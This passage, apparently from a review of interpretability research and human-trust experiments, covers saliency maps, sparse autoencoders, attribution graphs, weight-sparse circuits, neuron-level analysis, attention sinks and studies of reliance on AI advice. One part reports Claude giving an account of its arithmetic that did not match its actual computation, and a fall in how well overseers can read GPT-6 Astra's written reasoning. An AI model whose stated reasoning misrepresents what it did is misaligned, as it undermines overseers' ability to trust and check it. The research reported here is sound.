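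For images, Rudin's main evidence is a network with an added "prototype" layer. The network compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs and adds up the similarities to reach an answer. For example, it might identify a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. But ordinary layers still compute the similarity, and a user may not be able to tell why the network considers two patches alike. The case for interpretable models is therefore much less certain for X-rays than for credit and bail decisions, where it is strong.

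Rudin gives one X-ray example, from Zech and colleagues, who found in 2018 that their pneumonia network was using the word "portable", which was printed on some of the films. She says an interpretable model, or even a black box with an explanation, would have exposed this. That is probably right for a printed word, which a saliency map can highlight, but it is less clear for a faint difference in contrast between two machines, which would be spread over the whole film.

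### What attributions leave out about architecture

None of these methods addresses the complaint that designers cannot justify their architectures. Sundararajan's team required integrated gradients to give the same attributions for any two networks that produce the same output for every input, however differently they are built. For example, doubling all of the first unit's weights in the small X-ray network, including its constant, and halving the weight on its output would leave every answer unchanged. A redesign with more layers could also leave the answers unchanged. Shapley values meet the same requirement because they depend only on outputs. An attribution therefore cannot show why a team chose one of two designs with identical outputs, or which would be easier to train.

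Maps from the methods that failed the sanity checks depend on both the input and the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that these maps may reveal something about the tendencies an architecture has before training. That might interest a network designer, but it would not help a radiologist who wants to know what the network learned.

Attributions can still help a team study the effects of a design choice. If, across several random seeds, networks with a new layer consistently gave less weight to surgical ink than those without the layer, the team would have a reason to prefer the layer. The team would not yet know why it had that effect.

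Interpretable models come closer to providing a design rationale. Rudin's colleagues added the prototype layer for a reason they could state in advance, and it concerns something a user can check. But a readable model can also have an unexplained design. The X-ray model uses twelve measurements, and its designers do not know why twelve worked better than twenty. A radiologist could still read the list, notice that no measurement covered the base of the left lung, and predict that the model would miss pneumonia there.

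## Studies of the computations inside trained networks

An attribution may show that a network used the surgical ink in a photograph, but not what the network did with it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps between input and output. They look for features, which are properties of an input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". They then trace circuits, the connections through which some features activate others and eventually produce the output. To check their account, they switch a feature off or turn it up and see whether the output changes as they predicted. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, found a feature in the company's model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could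 Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A natural place to look for features is in a network's hidden units, which researchers call neurons. In 2020 a team that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata described a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

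The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons and five concepts, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an X-ray network has only two internal values with which to represent a cloudy patch, a pacemaker and a printed label. It could give each a direction, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

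$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

A film with only a cloudy patch produces the values (1, 0). A later layer measures how much of each feature is present by multiplying these values by each feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. This gives 1 for the patch and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU turns the negative results into zero, so the final result is exactly right. A film with both a patch and a pacemaker produces (0.5, 0.87), and each feature registers at half its strength. If all three features are present, the values cancel to (0, 0), the same as for a film with none of them.

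Superposition therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each of the three features appears independently in 1% of films, two or more appear together in about 3 films in 10,000. The first value is hard to interpret on its own because it changes whenever any of the three features appears.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate overlapping features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a transformer with a single layer. The autoencoder takes the vector $x$ of the neurons' outputs and encodes it as a much longer list of feature strengths,

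$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e).$$

It then tries to reconstruct the original vector from that list,

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Training sets the weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimize

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder leaves most features at zero for any one input. Some versions omit the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

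An autoencoder that had found the three directions would need only one active feature for the film with the cloudy patch. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0.1. Reducing the feature's strength from 1 to 0.95 lowers the loss to $0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.0975$, so the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the feature's strength.

Bricken and colleagues extracted thousands of features from a layer of 512 neurons, and many were easy to interpret. Later work was less encouraging. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model got different features, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Chris Potts of Stanford University, in *Methodological disaster zone*, points out that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple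 baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting and controlling concepts in language models. When researchers trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, a check similar to the one Adebayo's team used for saliency maps, the usual summary scores often could not show whether an autoencoder had found anything the network had learned.

### Tracing one circuit

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another during a single response. They replaced the model's feed-forward layers with sparse features trained to imitate them, and held the attention shares fixed at the values the model had used on the prompt. Each feature's input then becomes a weighted sum of earlier features, which makes it easy to calculate how much each one contributes. For example, an earlier feature with a strength of 2.0 and a connection weight of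 0.3 contributes 0.6. An error term makes up the difference between the substitute and the original layers.

For one of their graphs, the researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The graph showed that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were already active at the break between the two lines and influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. The researchers had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit", which is good evidence that the feature was part of a plan.

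The researchers reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are mostly successes. The method holds the attention shares fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to some words and not others. At the same success rate, a team using a network to read X-rays could explain its output for 25 of 100 flagged films, and would have no particular reason to expect the network's mistakes to be among those 25.

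### Networks with most weights set to zero

According to Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), another problem with learned features is that a circuit made of them may partly reflect which features the researchers chose, because each feature stands in for a complicated calculation that nobody has fully understood. The team tried to avoid this by training transformers whose own neurons were easier to understand.

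They trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually increasing the proportion of zeros. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron had so few connections that the model had little opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or roughly an 86% probability on the right token. They removed the rest of the model by freezing every other part at its average value. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

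One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. A researcher can check every step, much as a person can check the eleven-weight X-ray network.

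A circuit for closing lists is more relevant to trust, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict a failure. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding tokens, and adds a second closing bracket if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model adds the second closing bracket. Among 40 tokens, they give only 0.05, so the model should omit it. The team tested longer lists and found this error in both the complete model and the isolated circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability also made it.

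The team made this prediction without a theory of why transformers work. Pomerleau could likewise have predicted his network's failure if he had known that it relied on the roadside grass. Ordinary testing could also have found the error in the transformer, but only if someone had thought to vary the length of the lists.

At a fixed total size, the sparse models became less capable as Gao and colleagues removed more weights. The team calls sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and considers them unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to understand, but the team had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models understandable. SmolLM3, a small language model by current standards, has 3 billion weights. The team chose the three circuits it studied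 by hand for their apparent simplicity, and studying each one took about a day.

The team has begun to apply the method to existing models by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. The results are preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this was not true of ordinary models.

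OpenAI's sparse models were designed for the same kind of reason as the prototype layer that Rudin's colleagues added. The designers stated in advance why removing connections should make circuits smaller, then measured the circuits. Their reason does not explain why transformers predict code well.

### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for concepts that a model is ready to mention, even if it has not yet done so. Bownds (2026) describes their tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how a small change in each internal value affects each output. The lens averages these effects over many contexts. Suppose that raising one internal value by 1 raises the score for the word "pneumonia" by 2 in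 one context and by 1 in another. The average effect is 1.5, so a value of 0.4 on a new prompt contributes 0.6 to the score for "pneumonia".

The team calls the representations found in this way the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace", a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available for speech and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains unconscious. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. They helped develop the global workspace theory, and they wrote their commentary after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, while the team was still revising the work partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore useful expert criticism but not fully independent. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a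 small example on an open model and concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

An auditor could use the lens to notice a concept that influences a model but never appears in its answer. The lens is less suited to showing that nothing is wrong, because most of the model's processing lies outside the J-space. The lens also averages over many contexts, so it may miss an effect that occurs only in unusual ones.

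Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text affects the answer, because the model uses its earlier words to choose later ones, and researchers can measure the effect by editing a step. But the text is only a partial record of the computation, since the layers may do other work that never appears in it. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59, and found that one path approximated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When they asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one. Claude wrote that account after giving the answer, so it could not have contributed to the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell from a model's written reasoning what it is doing, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Developers therefore need to test how informative the written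 reasoning is for each new model.

### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who had helped to find the cat-and-car neuron, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misunderstood it. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in a cat's face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table, and round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata concludes that researchers can understand most neurons without first training an autoencoder to untangle them.

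He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related inputs during training. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The things grouped this way have some connection, even if it is hard to see at first, whereas superposition would group unrelated things because they seldom occur together.

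Some of Cammarata's evidence concerns architecture. Researchers had found almost no understandable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added improvements that designers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. If other researchers confirm this, some architectural changes meant only to improve learning also made networks easier to understand.

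The essay's estimates for language models are preliminary and come from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how strong an output must be to count and on what people consider one job.

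In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, were interpretable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he has since rechecked a random sample of 500 of them with better tools and now believes about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but the definition of "one main meaning" matters much more. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, adds that the 1.7% for the old model and the 90% for the new one are not directly comparable.

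Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small feed-forward networks, called experts. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the description to tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

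That accuracy is less impressive for finding rare activations in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the model misjudges 5% of both active and inactive passages. For every 1,000 passages, it would have a 95% chance of identifying the active one but would also wrongly flag about 50 inactive ones, so fewer than one in fifty of the passages it flagged would strongly activate the neuron.

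### Objections to Cammarata's argument

Some researchers think Cammarata defines a neuron's single job too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the V-shape neuron still detects cats and cars. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

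The dispute becomes more precise when researchers examine what a neuron does to the output as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron that increases the score of the word "John" for questions on two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of an autoencoder do. These results support Cammarata's advice to study neurons directly, whether or not his 90% figure is right.

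*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, raises another objection, about scale. It reports tests on 23 open models of how many neurons each needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post also points out that Goodfire's count left out one expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, the tested model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, more than twice the published 7.8%.

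Even a correct description of every neuron might not reveal what they do together. Nanda worries, according to the Hindustan Times, that a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to a harmful plan when active with another. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and circuits usually involve more than two neurons. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center believes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models, a figure quoted in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), while Cammarata finds most neurons readable. Both views may be reasonable because Hilton is talking about the whole computation, not the individual parts that Cammarata describes.

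*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of text matters too. Developers want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, but a neuron that seems to have one role on ordinary text may have another on unusual text. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that usually relates to Colorado but has a rare role involving tornadoes. A description of a neuron is therefore subject to distribution shift, as a hospital's error rate is.

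### Induction heads and the second attention layer

Most of this work explains what a network learned in training. On the research podcast AXRP (2023), host Daniel Filan distinguished between using mechanistic interpretability to judge whether a particular model reasons well and using it to understand deep learning in general, for example why the loss suddenly falls during training. Researchers need that general understanding to explain an architecture. They have come closest to it with induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text.

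Suppose a report says "Dr Okafor read the first film" and later mentions "Dr" again. A model with an induction head can predict "Okafor", even if that name never appeared in its training data. It needs two attention heads in different layers:

1. In the earlier layer, a head at each token copies information from the token before it. The vector for "Okafor" now records that "Dr" came before it.
2. In the later layer, a head at the second "Dr" searches for a token that followed "Dr". It finds "Okafor" and raises the score for that name.

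A standard transformer with only one attention layer cannot do this. When its head compares the second "Dr" with "Okafor", the vector for "Okafor" contains information only about that token and its position, so the head cannot tell that "Dr" came before it. The model can still memorize common names that follow "Dr", but it cannot use this mechanism to predict a new one.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this account in 2022. In models with at least two attention layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and the models' ability to learn from earlier text improved sharply at the same time. One-layer models did not show this improvement. The researchers then changed the architecture so that the vector a head uses to find each token could include information from the previous token. With this change, a one-layer model could form induction heads, and it showed the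 same improvement. This is strong evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in small models, but the evidence for large models is mostly that the two occur together.

A designer can now explain why a transformer benefits from a second attention layer and predict the effect of changing how the layers pass information along. This is a clear exception to step 1 of the four-step argument. But researchers found the explanation only after transformers had been in use for years, and it covers only a small part of the design. It cannot explain why 16 layers did better than 12 in Hugging Face's experiment.

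The same mechanism could cause an error if the report mentioned both Dr Okafor and Dr Lindqvist, because both names would match and the model would need further information to choose between them. Gao and colleagues found a similar two-step circuit in one of their sparse models that tracked whether a variable held a set or a string. One head copied the variable's name to the place where the program defined it, and another used that copy to find the variable's type.

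### Attention sinks and gated attention

Attention sinks are uninformative tokens, often the first in a text, that receive attention because the softmax makes the attention shares add up to one. Softpick was designed to eliminate these sinks.

Suppose a head has nothing to retrieve from a passage of four tokens. If it gives all of them a score of 0, each gets a share of 0.25, and the head adds an average of irrelevant information to the current token. Training can avoid this by raising the first token's score to 6, which gives it a share of

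$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 3} \approx 0.993.$$

If the information the head copies from the first token is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, so the sink effectively turns it off.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues gave each head a more direct way to switch off. They multiply its output by a gate that depends on the current token $x$:

$$\text{output} = \text{sigmoid}(Gx) \odot \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

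Here $a_j$ is the share of attention given to token $j$, $v_j$ is the information copied from it, $G$ is a learned table of weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If an entry of $Gx$ is −6, the gate multiplies that part of the output by about 0.0025, so the head can keep its output near zero without an attention sink. The team trained an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model on 3.5 trillion tokens, and found no attention sink in either when the gates were sparse, meaning mostly close to zero.

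This is good evidence for the explanation, because removing the supposed need for a sink also removed the sink. Whether the change makes a better model is less clear. Qiu and colleagues reported improvements, but gated attention brought no significant gain in Zhao's 2026 comparison. The reported improvements also can't all be attributed to the missing sinks, because the gate puts a nonlinearity between two weighted sums that a standard attention layer applies in a row. This lets the layer compute more functions, whether or not it had a sink.

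A sink can also be useful. The list-closing model of Gao and colleagues used one to turn its average of opening brackets into a yes-or-no decision. If the sink has a score of 10, a competing token with a score of 2 gets only 0.03% of the attention, while one with a score of 18 gets 99.97%. A designer who removed the sink would have to ensure the model had another way to make this decision.

Knowing about sinks can help people avoid misreading a network's attention. If an X-ray transformer directs most of its attention to a blank corner of the film, a radiologist might conclude that it is using a mark there. But the corner could be a sink, from which the network takes almost no information.

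## Experiments and surveys on people's trust

An accurate explanation of how a network works helps users only if it leads them to better decisions. Researchers test this by giving people a task and an AI system's advice, with or without an explanation, and recording how often they follow the advice. They call following wrong advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice underreliance.

An explanation can raise trust without improving any decisions. Suppose a network classifies 100 chest X-rays by whether they show pneumonia and gets 80 right. A radiologist accepts 72 of the correct answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. She is right about 84 X-rays, because she also rejects 12 wrong answers. When the network adds explanations, she accepts 76 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so she is still right about 84. Her trust would be better placed only if the explanations helped her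 tell the correct answers from the wrong ones.

### Showing people the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the most direct kind of transparency, which is to show people the whole model. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on estimating the prices of New York apartments. The model was linear, so the researchers could display all of it. One version used two features:

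$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000.$$

Another model used eight features, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only the predicted price. The two models gave the same rounded price for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came almost entirely from how the models were presented.

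In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Another 252 gave estimates without a model. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people using the eight-feature model as a black box (p = 0.5). Following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

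The experiment also included two apartments that the model overpriced. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula put it at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this mistaken price than people who could not. The difference was small, about $37,000 or a fifth of a standard deviation, judging from the paper's variance figures. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the two-feature model overpriced it by $541,000. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one, and those who saw a formula did worst.

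All four experiments included the three-bathroom apartment. The table converts the paper's test statistics into standard deviations to show how much closer people stayed to the mistaken price when they could see the formula.

| Experiment | People compared | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3. Own estimate before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 |
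| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. Warning that the apartment is unusual | 403 | 0.00 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. This fits the results, since the harm disappeared when people had to study the apartment first or when a message in red pointed out its unusual layout. The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the model's. Someone who first guessed $800,000, saw a prediction of $1.2 million and settled on $1 million would have moved half the way. People moved about as far for the two-feature formula as for the eight-feature black box. They also moved about the same distance when the researchers labelled the black box a human expert.

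These results weaken one argument for interpretable models, that users will catch a readable model's mistakes. Readable models can still help people find mistakes, since the researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment after reading the formula and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms. A hospital might therefore gain more by giving a readable model to the people who audit it than by showing its formula to a busy radiologist. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake, and a doctor who used the same model every day might learn its weaknesses.

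### Explanations and wrong advice

Many earlier experiments found that explanations made people more accurate, but in those experiments the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone correctly classified 51% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The AI classified 87% correctly, and people with the AI's help got 75% right. In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the AI.

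In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by choosing tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either influential words found with LIME or a phrase a person had picked out. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

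On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. People who also saw highlighted words supporting the AI's answer were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.24). Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

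Explanations changed people's behaviour in ways the averages did not show. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the example of the radiologist. For the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books unaided. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have become more cautious after seeing a few obvious errors.

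The team also tried explanations that gave reasons for two answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer did not help them find a better one.

The logic questions are especially relevant to language models, although nobody in the experiment used a chatbot. One of the researchers had adapted the written arguments from a textbook or made them up to support whichever answer the AI gave, so they did not describe the AI's reasoning. An argument unconnected to the computation could therefore persuade people, and a chatbot can write such an argument for almost any answer.

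### Clinicians and a biased model

In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a more realistic case. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used written case histories to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. An AI model rated how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers assigned clinicians at random to see the ratings alone or with a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

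The survey ran in 13 US states from April 2022 to January 2023. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations and 231 did not, and that each read nine cases. Each clinician saw six AI predictions, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

Clinicians diagnosed patients correctly about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Their heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in very old patients, but did not help clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

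The design resembles the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed for warranted trust, in which researchers damage the model and see whether trust falls. If the clinicians' trust had been warranted, they would have stopped following the biased models, and accuracy would have stayed near 73%. The heat maps contained a clue to the problem, but to use it, a clinician had to notice that the maps highlighted bone, realize that bone density can indicate age, and conclude that the model was relying on age too heavily. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians need to understand what an explanation is communicating, not only the explanation itself.

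Other medical experiments have also found little benefit from heat maps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Practice may explain part of both increases, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence.

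Tests that leave out the AI's mistakes can produce the strongest-sounding results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the experiment included only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who always agreed with the AI would have earned a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge this limit and recommend testing explanations with different kinds of AI errors.

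### When explanations reduced overreliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations did help people reject wrong advice. In five studies with 731 people, participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

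In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of different sizes. Highlighted paths made no clear difference to overreliance on grids of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but they reduced it on grids of 50 by 50. The estimated reduction, a coefficient in a statistical model, was 1.74, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. People with highlighted paths were also more accurate on the large mazes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In a small maze, finding the exit is already easy, so an explanation saves little work. In a large one, following a highlighted path is much quicker than solving the maze. The other studies support this account:

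- Written directions ("left, left, up") describe the same path but take longer to check, and people who received them overrelied about as much as people who had no explanation.
- When the AI coloured the part of the path beyond the wall blue, none of the wrong answers fooled the participants. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate of overreliance may be somewhat above zero.
- In a study of 114 people, overreliance fell when the bonus for each correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

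If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking its answer can save a participant at most 10 cents per maze at the higher bonus rate (0.2 × 50 cents), but only a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Skipping the check at the lower rate would be quite sensible.

The main difference from the studies by Bansal's and Jabbour's teams is that anyone can verify the answer to a maze by tracing the path, and the researchers ensured that every wrong path had a visible mistake. A heat map can't be used to verify a pneumonia diagnosis in this way, because it can highlight the same part of the lung whether the model is right or wrong.

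The highlighted path also reveals almost nothing about how an AI works, including how it searched the maze or why it made a mistake. People in these studies placed their trust better because they could check the answers, even though they had no insight into the system. An X-ray network could similarly outline the shadow it classified as pneumonia for a radiologist to examine, even if nobody could explain the network's architecture. Some outputs, such as a patient's risk of dying within five years, offer nothing comparable to check, so trust in them has to rest on the system's track record.

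Real explanations may also be less revealing than the simulated ones. If a system showed a smooth, believable path to the wrong exit, people would find it much harder to notice the error.

### What people say and what they do

Asking people whether they trust a system is easier than measuring whether they rely on it, but stated trust and reliance can differ. In the first apartment experiment, people rated their confidence in the two-feature formula a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than others rated theirs in the eight-feature black box. Yet their estimates were no closer to the formula's predictions than the others' were to the black box's. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not statistically significant.

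People can also prefer an explanation that does not help them. Bansal's team asked participants whether the AI's help had been useful for the beer reviews. Of those whose display highlighted phrases chosen by people and showed both sides of doubtful cases, 70% said yes, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The two groups' accuracy did not reflect this preference. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, for example by delaying the explanation. Participants in that study did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

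The same caution applies to medical surveys. The review of medical imaging includes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for trust and understandability, but the survey did not test their decisions. In another reviewed study, 118 people without medical expertise understood and trusted "counterfactual" explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, more than they did LIME. Such ratings may help predict whether hospital staff will use a system, but they are poor evidence that staff will use it well.

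Explanations may not be the main reason some health professionals trust a model. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* concludes that successful deployment depends more on clinical performance, as judged by biomedical experts, and on people's initial attitudes than on the interface that presents explanations. Performance is a good basis for trust, but initial attitudes may have nothing to do with the system. The evidence is limited because the cases were artificial and some participants seem to have rushed through the questionnaire.

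People's stated trust in AI probably differs from their reliance on it partly because they answer surveys and make decisions under different conditions. A survey answer has no immediate consequences, and it may express an opinion about AI in general. A radiologist's decision about one film depends on how sure she already is, how long a check would take and how serious a mistake would be. She could say in a survey that she distrusts AI and still accept most of its answers at the end of a long shift.

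### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried to measure how often researchers run such tests. They worked with a librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, for titles and abstracts that paired a word like "explainable" or "interpretable" with "AI" or "machine learning". After excluding reviews and papers not in English, they had 18,254 papers.

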